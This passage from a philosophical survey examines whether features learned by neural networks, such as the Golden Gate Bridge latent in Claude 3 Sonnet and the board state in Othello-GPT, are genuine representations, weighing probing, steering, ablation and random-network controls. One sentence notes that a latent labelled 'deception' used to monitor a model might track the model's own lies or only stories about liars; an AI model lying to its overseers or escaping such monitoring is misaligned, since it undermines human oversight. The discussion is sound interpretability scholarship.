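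Akagi agrees that firing pins don't represent, but questions whether the receptor notion is a charitable description of what cognitive scientists do. If it isn't, the absurd conclusion that firing pins represent is a reason to reject Ramsey's account of the science rather than the science itself. This seems right, since researchers who find a cell that responds to edges usually also believe that it contributes to seeing. But it leaves open what standard scientists do use.

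Ward (2026) proposes, more specifically, that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if the system can decouple it from particular behaviours. The firing pin fails this test because it does only one thing, and the frog's cells also fail if all they can do is trigger a snap. A state that indicates food could pass if a hungry animal used it to approach the food, a full one to ignore the food, and a third to remember the place for later. No single response could then replace the state, which is a good reason to treat it as standing for the food.

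Ramsey's line between relays and maps may also be less sharp than he needs. The heights of the mercury in a thermometer have the same order as the temperatures that cause them, so a thermometer corresponds structurally to temperature. The same is true of any receptor that responds more strongly to more of something. Structure alone therefore does not separate the groove from the rods. The groove can also guide the car without any contact with the road, which is close to Haugeland's idea of standing in for what is absent. A mechanism could do this to different degrees, for instance by guiding behaviour for a second or a year after its object disappears.

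### Smolensky: truth as meeting goals

Smolensky gave an early account of this kind in a few paragraphs of his 1988 article. He first argues that a physical system must satisfy a large number of goals in a wide variety of environments to be cognitive (hypothesis 19). The system need not have these goals in mind. A river satisfies only the goal of going downhill, while a cockroach keeps its intake of food and oxygen, and even its chance of getting smashed, within narrow limits. He admits that the number of goals depends on which environments one considers. A river can deliver messages from A to B if A and B are in the right places, but a homing pigeon can do so in many more situations.

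According to hypothesis 22, such a system adopts different internal states in different environmental conditions, and its states are veridical (true to those conditions) to the extent that it meets its goals. If the goal is prediction, a state is veridical insofar as it leads to correct predictions. The philosopher William Bechtel builds on this idea in his commentary, saying that how we interpret processes inside a system depends on how they help it meet its goals. He argues that because no system is perfectly adapted to its environment, an interpretation must also show how the system fails, and that this is how its states can be about things that do not exist.

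Hypothesis 22 has a counterpart to each part of the stands-for condition. The environment fixes which state the system adopts, the system uses the state to meet its goals, and failure to meet them counts as error. Smolensky also explains why the relation matters to the use. He stresses that a network's processing doesn't directly depend on whether its states are true, and is in this sense as formal as the manipulation of symbols. The network makes valid predictions because learning has already extracted information from the environment and stored it in the weights. Similarly, the state in Dretske's bird has its effects now because of what it indicated in the past.

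The hypothesis does less well at determining what a state represents. "The corresponding environmental states" could include every condition that occurs with a given internal state, so the frog's cells could again correspond to flies, food or dark spots. Success also differs from truth, since a frog can represent a fly correctly and still miss it because of a gust of wind. Smolensky's requirement that the system succeed in many environments reduces the role of luck but does not remove it.

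Smolensky then admits that when a system fails to meet its goals, we can't in general trace the failure to one state or part of a state. This matters a great deal for single units. Suppose a network predicts the total number of cars in two car parks by adding the values of two hidden units. The values are 4 and 5, so it predicts 9, but there are 10 cars. Perhaps the first unit should have been 5, or the second 6. If we knew that the first unit stood for the number of cars on the left, we could count them to check its value. But hypothesis 22 is meant to specify what makes a state true or false, and here it only lets us conclude that the network as a whole was wrong.

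He compares this to a scientific theory. When a prediction fails, the failure counts against the whole theory, and scientists have to decide which part to change. The theory's abstract terms are accurate only by helping to predict what we can observe.

Smolensky points out that learning procedures do assign blame for errors, and he considers this one of their main achievements. But this kind of blame doesn't establish which value was false. In the example, a typical procedure would calculate that a higher value of either unit would have reduced the error, and would adjust the weights to raise both, which makes the next prediction better.

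If a unit's value can't be false by itself, it doesn't satisfy the stands-for condition by itself. This is hard to reconcile with Smolensky's claim that single units correspond to fine-grained features. A unit might still correlate with such a feature or contribute to a larger pattern that is true or false, but neither gives the unit content of its own that could be false.

The problem may be less serious over many cases than in a single one. Suppose we watch the network for a year and find that it predicts correctly whenever the first unit matches the number of cars on the left and the second matches the number on the right, and that its errors grow when either match fails. On Shea's account, the match then helps explain the network's success, so we can say that the first unit stands for the cars on the left. We could also say which unit was wrong when the network predicted 9. This is possible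 only because each unit has a stable role. If the units' roles depend heavily on context, as Smolensky thinks they often do, we can at best assign content to patterns.

### How four disciplines use the word

Some disputes about representation arise because researchers mean different things by the word. Baker and colleagues compare its use in philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science, and divide the uses into three levels. They stress that each level suits different questions, and that the higher levels are not more correct than the lower ones.

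| Level | What makes a state a representation | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on something | Nothing |
| Usable | It carries information relevant to a goal, in a format that a later process could use, or at least one of the two | A brain area that identifies faces responds to an electrical socket |
| Used | It actually affects later processing or behaviour | A hand closes on empty air, because of a state that would normally go with an object there |

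Computer scientists often treat representation as a matter of information, so that any hidden layer of a network represents its input. This makes layers easy to compare mathematically, but it can't account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches to the wrong side of a cup. The state of the visual system carries as much information as before, so the error can't be a loss of information.

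Usability depends on whether the information is relevant and whether it is accessible, and it can be one without the other. The retina carries information about which object someone is looking at, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. A rat's brain may hold easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help it find the food. A linear probe mainly tests whether information is in an accessible format, assuming that later parts of the system could read it in the same way.

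Only the level of use requires a state to affect the rest of the system. Parts of the brain may carry information about the movement of every dot on a screen, although only some of this activity influences a person's judgement of the dots' overall direction. Researchers interested in that judgement would call only the influential activity a representation. But this standard can exclude too much. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it has stored something that won't help them respond appropriately until they learn the language.

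At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. The answers varied widely, but no one reported publishing at a higher level than they thought at. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the worry that researchers sometimes show only that information is present and mean something stronger when they call it a representation.

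The three levels don't settle the dispute about the firing pin. Baker and colleagues deliberately define the user of a representation in a weak sense, as whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task. By that definition, a gun's firing mechanism could be a user of the pin. They also acknowledge that a state might be a representation at all three levels in a system that has no mind and understands nothing.

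A state can affect behaviour without doing so because of its content. A stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because the damage has content relevant to prey. If an experimenter stimulated the right neurons, the frog might snap at a worm that isn't there, and it would do so because of the content of the neurons' activity. Since both the stroke and the stimulation affect the frog's behaviour, a researcher who wants to tell the two kinds of cause apart needs a hypothesis about what the activity normally does for the frog, and has to show that the stimulated frog behaves as it would if there were a worm.

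## The case that learned features represent

Researchers can read and change every activation value in a neural network, which nobody can do with a frog's brain. They can therefore test experimentally whether a network's variables meet the philosophical conditions on representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed how to do this for language models, and later authors have argued that some learned features meet these conditions.

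### Harding's three tests

Harding starts from explanations that researchers already give. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher says that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The explanation may be false, but it only makes sense if something in BERT can represent a word as a verb even when it isn't one.

Harding divides a network at some layer. The part before it turns an input into an activation vector, and the part after it, the consumer, turns the vector into an output. The vectors represent a property if they carry information about it (Information), the network uses that information to perform its task (Use), and a vector could in principle misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). She presents these three criteria as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a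 definition.

A probe tests for Information. Its average error on new inputs, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the property that remains once one knows the vector. If half the texts are in French and half in English, the uncertainty about the language is 1 bit before one knows the vector. A probe with an average error of 0.1 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the language.

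Use is harder to test. Harding proposes removing the information from a vector, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and checking whether the network performs worse. But nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so it is unclear exactly what to remove. She therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. These must be successful and of a kind that the later layers could plausibly resemble, such as linear probes or the smallest ones that work. An intervention removes the information if it increases the uncertainty in the outputs of all these probes. For example, if the probability a probe assigns to French falls from 95 to 50 per cent, the uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit.

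Harding adds a control: probes for other properties should give roughly the same answers after the intervention as before. This is needed because one vector can carry information about many properties. To choose "waves" in "The man with the children waves at us", BERT may use both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. If an intervention damaged the information about both, we couldn't tell from a worse result which one mattered.

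According to Harding, a vector misrepresents a property if the later layers use it in their usual way and then treat the input as having a property it lacks. A researcher can use this definition to test the explanation about "waltzes". If the explanation is right, probes should classify the word as a verb, and BERT should accept the sentence once the vector is changed so that the probes classify the word as a noun.

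### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together meant to be sufficient for representation. A state represents something if the state carries information about that thing (INFORMATION), the system can exploit that information (EXPLOITABILITY), exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing (BEHAVIOR), and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour (ROLE). Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it.

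Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. A person who can use the map only to soak up spilled milk can't exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printing factory had in stock, but nothing its owner does has to do with ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Successful behaviour is not enough to establish any of this. In another of Yetman's examples, Maha is driving home when her partner asks her to collect the children from school, and she has never driven there from where she is. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school, and one has to look inside the system to find out which.

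A probe may detect something that merely goes along with the property of interest. Yetman discusses an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the vectors carry some information about truth. That is correct, but it makes the INFORMATION condition easy to meet, so whether the vectors represent truth depends mostly on the other three conditions.

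Harding's criteria always concern a particular task, whereas Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps with any journey in the city. Yetman also drops Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be able to be inaccurate, because accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that gets every other street wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), also call the criterion redundant for their purposes, which concern belief. But the highway example shows only that an inaccurate representation can be good enough for some purposes, not that something could be a representation without being able to be inaccurate. The example even relies on the map being wrong about the other streets.

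### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known learned feature, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activation vectors from the model's middle layer. It was one of about 34 million latents in their largest dictionary.

Nearly all of this latent's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, though it also activated more weakly on similar bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after deleting any English in brackets. In every language, the bridge latent was the most active on average. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE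 had been trained only on text.

To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text behind each of about 1,000 activations matched it. The match was very good for strong activations and worse for weak ones. They had chosen this latent because it was easy to interpret, so it isn't typical of the dictionary. They found it harder to measure how reliably the latent responds when a text is about the bridge. Even so, these results are good evidence for Information. A different SAE might have divided up the same vectors differently, but that would not remove the information from them.

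In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz see such features as the basis of what they call conceptual understanding. A person who has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise it from the description "San Francisco's most famous landmark", in a photograph or in another language. The latent similarly brings these inputs together in one state. On their view, a model needs more than such features to grasp facts, which connect features to each other, or the principles behind those facts.

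They accept that a sceptic could call the latent a mere correlate, since any model that predicts text well will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. As evidence that the latent also affects the model's behaviour, they cite a steering experiment. When asked about its physical form, Claude had answered that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. After Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system actively exploits the feature, and Yetman concludes that it appears to meet all four conditions.

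The latent would be wrong if it were strongly active on a text about a different bridge and this led Claude to treat that bridge as the Golden Gate. For example, if Claude placed Lisbon's similar red suspension bridge in San Francisco, and stopped doing so when a researcher set the latent to zero, the case would satisfy Misrepresentation. The weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks are harder to classify. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation may express low confidence, or that the landmark is related to the bridge, and neither would be a mistake by the model. They also suggest that the SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features, which would be a fault in the SAE.

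### What steering leaves open

Steering proves that changing a value changes the output, but not that the model normally uses the value or that the value has its effects because of what it represents.

In a hypothetical layer with two units, texts about the bridge produce the vector (0.99, 0.14) and other texts produce (0, 0). No later part of the network uses the first unit. The second makes the model write about the bridge, but only if its value is above 1. An SAE learns the direction (0.99, 0.14), and an analyst correctly observes that it is active only for texts about the bridge. At its normal strength of 1, the direction has no effect on the output, because the second unit reaches only 0.14. At ten times that strength, the second unit reaches 1.4 and the model starts to write about the bridge. Steering can therefore have a strong effect on the output even when the model does not use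 the direction at its normal strength.

Claude is unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows why the size of the change matters. An experimenter who stimulates a frog's neurons has to show that the frog behaves as it would if a worm were there. The most famous steering result, in which Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, doesn't meet this standard, because Claude does not normally claim to be the bridge when someone mentions it. The result is still useful evidence. The researchers had based the label only on texts that activate the latent, and it correctly predicted the topic when they forced the latent to be active elsewhere. But a direction that merely made the words "Golden Gate" more probable could have a similar effect.

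Another latent from the same study provides better evidence of use. It responded to a misspelt variable name in Python code, to similar bugs in C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude correct code and forced the latent to a high value, Claude predicted an error message. When they gave it faulty code and forced the latent to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both times, Claude behaved as if the code were in the condition the latent indicated, although it wasn't, which supports Misrepresentation as well as Use. Making certain words more probable can't explain the second result, because the right output depends on the rest of the code. But the changes to the latent were again large, and these are individual demonstrations, not success rates.

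Ablation avoids unnatural values because it removes activity that the model itself produced. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far Claude's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on this prompt, so how active a latent is is a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

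When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers mattered most, and the one for California had little effect. Claude seems to have used the information about California only when the question called for it, as we would expect if the latent had its effects because of its content. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. Ablation can also miss a state that the model uses. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire, when either one alone would have burned it down.

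### A network that plays Othello

The other classic case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of Othello moves, such as "F5 D6 C3" (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times.

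According to Yetman, the network at its best made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data with a quarter of the possible games removed, its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time across the full range of games. The network could not have done this by memorising games, so the behaviour is robust in the sense of BEHAVIOR.

The evidence for Information comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a nonlinear probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a sufficiently powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activation vector and compute the board itself, even if the network had no representation of the board.

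Li and colleagues therefore edited Othello-GPT's activation vectors to correspond to a different board. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If an edit turns the middle disc black, the move no longer traps anything in that row. A network that uses the edited state should then stop predicting the move, unless it traps a disc in another direction. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the edited boards, even boards that no series of legal moves could produce.

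This experiment supports Use, and both BEHAVIOR and ROLE, better than steering Claude does. The effect of changing one disc depends on the discs around it, so a direction that simply favoured certain moves would not produce the right pattern. The experiment also supports Misrepresentation, because the list of moves stays the same when the network's state is edited. The edited state no longer matches the actual game, and the network may predict moves that are illegal in it.

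An error that the network makes without an edit would be more convincing. When a probe's output differs from the real board, either the network or the probe may be wrong. To tell which, one would have to find an illegal move that the network predicts, check that the probes show a wrong disc that would make the move legal, and see whether correcting that disc removes the prediction. Only about one in 10,000 predicted moves is illegal, so there are few candidates.

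Nanda and colleagues later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. If 1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", the value for a black disc changes sign every turn, so a linear probe cannot reliably detect black discs from it. This explains why Li and colleagues had succeeded only with nonlinear probes.

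With the new labels, linear probes worked. Nanda and colleagues tested them on 1,000 new games and compared them with a probe trained on a network with random weights. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction at each layer, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. Hazineh and colleagues, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), obtained similar probe results and made their edits at just one layer. Since a linear probe is too simple to work out a game of Othello, these results largely answer the worry that the probe computes the board instead of the network. They also show that a probe's accuracy doesn't settle what the network represents, since the first probes predicted black and white accurately although the network keeps track of the board in other terms.

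Othello-GPT doesn't use the board for every prediction. Late in a game almost every empty square is a legal move, and the network often computes its move before it has computed the state of the board. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may make its behaviour less like that of a mind. The narrow rules are hardly evidence against representation, though, because they still take the state of the board as input.

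### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiment to seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It trains them on Othello, then compares their internal vectors using methods that linguists developed to match word vectors across languages. The paper presents the results as more direct evidence that such models acquire a model of the board. If networks of different designs and sizes arrange their vectors alike, the game is a more likely cause than some quirk of one network. But comparing vectors can't show that the networks use them, so the evidence mainly concerns Information.

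The best evidence for Use in a general language model is the 2026 edits to GPT-OSS by McCoy and colleagues, which had the intended effect about 90 per cent of the time. These edits also support Misrepresentation, because when an edit replaces a number in a sum, the intended answer is right for the edited state but wrong for the text.

These edits didn't exaggerate anything, unlike the steering of Claude, because the size of each change came from a formula fitted to the model's ordinary vectors. The researchers also checked that moving an adjective changed its grammatical role and not only its place in the word order. This check is close to Harding's control, although its result was less clear for some relative clauses.

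Goldstein and Levinstein report that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku turns particular inputs into outputs. When the model writes rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word become active before it writes the line that ends with that word. Since the word is not yet in the text, the features can't simply be registering the input. Haugeland requires a representation to stand in for something absent. These features meet that requirement more clearly than the bridge latent, which is normally active when the bridge is being discussed.

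### One case for several theories

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do well whichever theory of representation one prefers. They take five conditions from the main theories and look for evidence on each. The table gives some of their examples.

| Condition | Evidence | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes find the state of the board | Othello-GPT |
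| The states affect behaviour | Edits to the board change the predicted moves | Othello-GPT |
| Reasoning follows familiar human patterns | It judges whether an object counts as a mop much as people do | GPT-4 |
| The states have the structure of what they represent | It extends colour names to new parts of the spectrum | GPT-3 |
| A process of selection produced the states | Training keeps weights that reduce errors | Language models in general |

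In the colour experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave the model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when codes and names were paired at random. The figure was 36 per cent when they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every code but preserved the relations between colours. The model can't have memorised the rotated pairs, so it must have relied on how the colours are related.

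But this is evidence about behaviour, and Maha's drive to the school shows that we can conclude little about inner states from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies of what happens inside the models. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in Llama-2 models that track where places are and when events happened. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of processes with hidden states, and found that the activation vectors were arranged like the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states.

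Surveying many theories makes the conclusion less dependent on any one of them. The method's weakness is that the evidence comes from different networks. If a theory requires both structure and use, the same state must have both, so finding structure in GPT-3 and use in Othello-GPT doesn't satisfy it. The board state in Othello-GPT comes closest to meeting every condition by itself, but it belongs to a small network that only predicts moves in a game.

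Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss negative results. Language models that have learned that A is B often fail to infer that B is A, and some models that predict well have incoherent maps of a city. They concede that the conditions are a matter of degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

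Steering leaves open whether a state has its effects because of what it is about, and selection matters most for this question. In biological theories, a state gets its function from what it did for an animal's ancestors, or from what the animal learned. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training also gives a network's states functions, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, since evolution and training both favour whatever works. Beckmann and Queloz cite a similar argument by Mollo and Millière. If a state has the function of representing the bridge, it is in error whenever it is active for something else.

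In Dretske's example, a bird's internal state came to cause avoidance because it indicated poisonous butterflies. Similarly, if training strengthened the connections from the bridge latent to later layers because the latent was active in texts about the bridge, then the latent has its effects because of its relation to those texts. Steering can't show this, but Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to expect it. A model that can tell texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge will predict both better, so training rewards the distinction.

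The argument makes such a history plausible for features in general but does not establish it for any particular one. Training adjusts all the weights together, so a direction can come to correlate with the bridge as a by-product of some other change that reduced the error. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a network during training and checking whether the direction began to track the bridge before later layers came to depend on it. They could also train a second network on texts where knowing about the bridge doesn't help to predict the next word, and check whether those layers still come to depend on the direction.

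## The case that learned features fall short of representing

Sceptics can accept that researchers find directions in a network, label them and use them to change what the network does, and still doubt that a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is about the bridge, or about anything.

### An engineering term

In machine learning, a representation is an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) consider this notion useful because engineers can compare, compress and edit such encodings without asking what fixes their content. But because the notion leaves that question open, calling a network's states representations doesn't show that they are about anything.

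Landau and Keren think the two senses get mixed up in, for example, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. To compare two models, researchers check whether inputs with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. Both might place a dog near a wolf and far from a car. Huh and colleagues found that models agree more as they get larger and better, even when one processes text and the other images. They suggest that the models are all approaching a description of the same underlying reality.

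Landau and Keren object that this agreement doesn't determine what any of the vectors stand for. They draw on a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about perception. When someone sees a dog, a chain of causes runs from the dog through the reflected light and the image on the retina to the brain. The brain state correlates with every link in the chain, so correlation can't explain why it stands for the dog and not for the light. The chain is even longer in a language model, running from the bridge to a person who sees it, to the sentence that person writes, to the sentence's tokens and then to an activation vector.

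Some of the agreement may also be accidental. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although a more local kind of agreement remained.

None of this shows that networks fail to represent. Landau and Keren accept moving from the engineering sense of "representation" to the philosophical one if researchers identify the vehicles, explain how they contribute to success and failure, and trace their causal role. They expect mechanistic interpretability to help with this. Harding's tests and Yetman's conditions set similar requirements, so the objection applies mainly to studies that only probe or compare activation vectors.

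### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights to test whether a label that fits a latent well is good evidence that the network represents what the label names.

They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. For a case in which labelling should fail, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the model could not recognise any word.

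The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each latent, then judged whether tokens marked in a set of passages activated it. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the case designed to fail were near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random models, but had tested only one-layer models.

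A random network can produce features with accurate labels because it usually starts from the same vector whenever it processes the same token. If its layers preserve enough of the difference between tokens, an SAE can find a direction that is active only on the token "bridge". The label "the word 'bridge'" is then correct, although the network has learned nothing about bridges or how people use the word. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure already in the text or add some of their own, and they leave open which explanation is right.

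They also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if a latent is active on a single token and 3 bits if its activity is divided equally among eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers encode more abstract properties. In random models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference, because a label like "the word 'bridge'" can be as accurate as "suspension bridges in any language".

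A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has recovered what a network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those for a random network. The explanation scores that Paulo and Belrose reported, for instance, would be easier to interpret with such a comparison.

The experiment is much weaker evidence against the bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to link these inputs. The result also does not weaken the evidence from interventions. Random networks predict text so badly that their features have no successful behaviour to explain, so the features fail Harding's Use criterion however well their labels fit. The features do carry information about words, which confirms that the Information criterion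 is easy to satisfy.

The problem may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues note that Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In text, many concepts have their own rare words, so even a random network separates them to some extent. No single move in a list of chess moves identifies a concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others.

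### The bridge, its name, or the words that follow

Suppose a latent is active whenever a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and later layers use it. The latent might stand for the bridge, for the expressions that name it, or for contexts in which words like "San Francisco" are likely to follow. These three usually occur together, but not always. The sentence "'Golden Gate Bridge' has sixteen letters" contains the name but is about spelling. The phrase "the orange suspension bridge at the entrance to San Francisco Bay" refers to the bridge without naming it. And if workers painted the bridge blue overnight, people would keep writing that it was orange until the news spread, so the bridge would have changed without any change in the texts or the likely next words.

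On an informational account, a state is about whatever it reliably indicates. The latent indicates something about the text, such as its topic or wording. It can't indicate that the bridge exists, because it switches on and off from one text to the next while the bridge is there all the time. Nor does it reliably indicate that the writer is near the bridge, because people often write about absent, past or imaginary things. One can trace the information back to the bridge through a long chain, but then one has to explain why the content is the bridge and not an earlier or later link, such as the writer's beliefs about it.

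On a consumer-based account such as Millikan's, the latent's content is whatever must be the case for the later layers to do their job in the normal way. If training has rewarded only text prediction, their job is to make the right next token probable. The latent helps them when the context is one in which words typical of bridge texts follow. This would still be true on the morning after the repainting, so the content is the context. If further training has rewarded true answers, success also depends on the bridge itself, and a model that still calls it orange has made a mistake about the bridge.

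A structural account derives content from relations among many states, so it gives little basis for assigning content to a single latent. Suppose the vectors for the bridge, Alcatraz and other places around the bay have the same arrangement as the places on a map. The vector in the bridge's position might then stand for the bridge. But people tend to mention neighbouring places together, so the same arrangement may also match how often the names occur together. Deciding between the map and these word statistics on a structural account requires knowing which match explains the model's success.

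| Account | Content if training rewarded only prediction | Content if training also rewarded truth |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The topic or wording of the text | The same, if the latent responds to the same texts |
| Consumer-based | Contexts in which certain words follow | The bridge |
| Structural | Either the place or the pattern of its name's use | Still either, but with more reason to expect the place |

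Some philosophers would not worry about this disagreement. In a footnote to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) say that concerns about whether content is determinate are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That is a good answer to someone who asks whether a thought is about a cow or its undetached parts, since nothing a scientist measures depends on it. But the choice between word and thing affects what counts as an error. The same answer about the bridge's colour is a success under one interpretation and a failure under another. The choice also matters to anyone who monitors a model with a latent labelled "deception", which might track the model's own lies or only stories about liars.

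### Williams on structural correspondence

Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment is a well-known argument that models trained only on text cannot connect words to what they stand for. An octopus finds the telegraph cable between two people on separate desert islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the cable and answers one person in the other's place. Its messages may seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with the fruit. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

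If content about coconuts requires a direct causal link to them, the octopus has no such content. Structural accounts seem to avoid this requirement, since a map can fit a territory that its user has never visited. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) assumes for the sake of argument that structural correspondence can sometimes ground content, and asks what evidence we would need to conclude that it does so in language models.

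Correspondences are easy to find. Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that three language models produce for colour words with standard three-dimensional colour coordinates. They found a modest but statistically significant match, so words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors. In Gurnee and Tegmark's study of dates and places, a model's activity for an event lay between its activity for earlier events and its activity for later ones.

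Williams warns that such a match could be a coincidence, since any structure matches many others. It could also be a side effect of the model matching the statistics of colour words, because people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. If the model's success depended only on the match with the words, it would represent facts about words rather than colours.

He therefore sets two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, is much like Mallory's requirement that some operation in the network use the relations between vehicles. The second, success relevance, requires that the system's success at its task depend on how closely its internal relations match the relations in the world. For example, distances between states in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its states, their match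 with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

As possible evidence for causal sensitivity, Williams discusses work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that when a language model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that changes the model's likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model processed other prompts, it could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often it only moved the right city up the list of likely words, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that the model may calculate the difference between the vectors for France and Paris and apply it to Poland. Even if it does, this would show only that the model is sensitive to this one relation.

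Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

He thinks the model's training determines which description is right. When a model learns by predicting text, the procedure does not test whether the most likely continuation is true. Many models are then trained further to give the kind of answer people prefer when they compare pairs of answers. If people prefer answers because they are honest and helpful, the meaning of the answers has helped to shape the model, and producing true answers becomes part of its task.

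Knowing a model's task still doesn't settle what its internal states are about. A model that only has to predict text might first work out a country's real capital, then replace it with a wrong answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It would be using an internal state that matches the world to help predict words. Another model could make the same predictions entirely from associations between country names and city names.

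### Whether training supplies the missing standard

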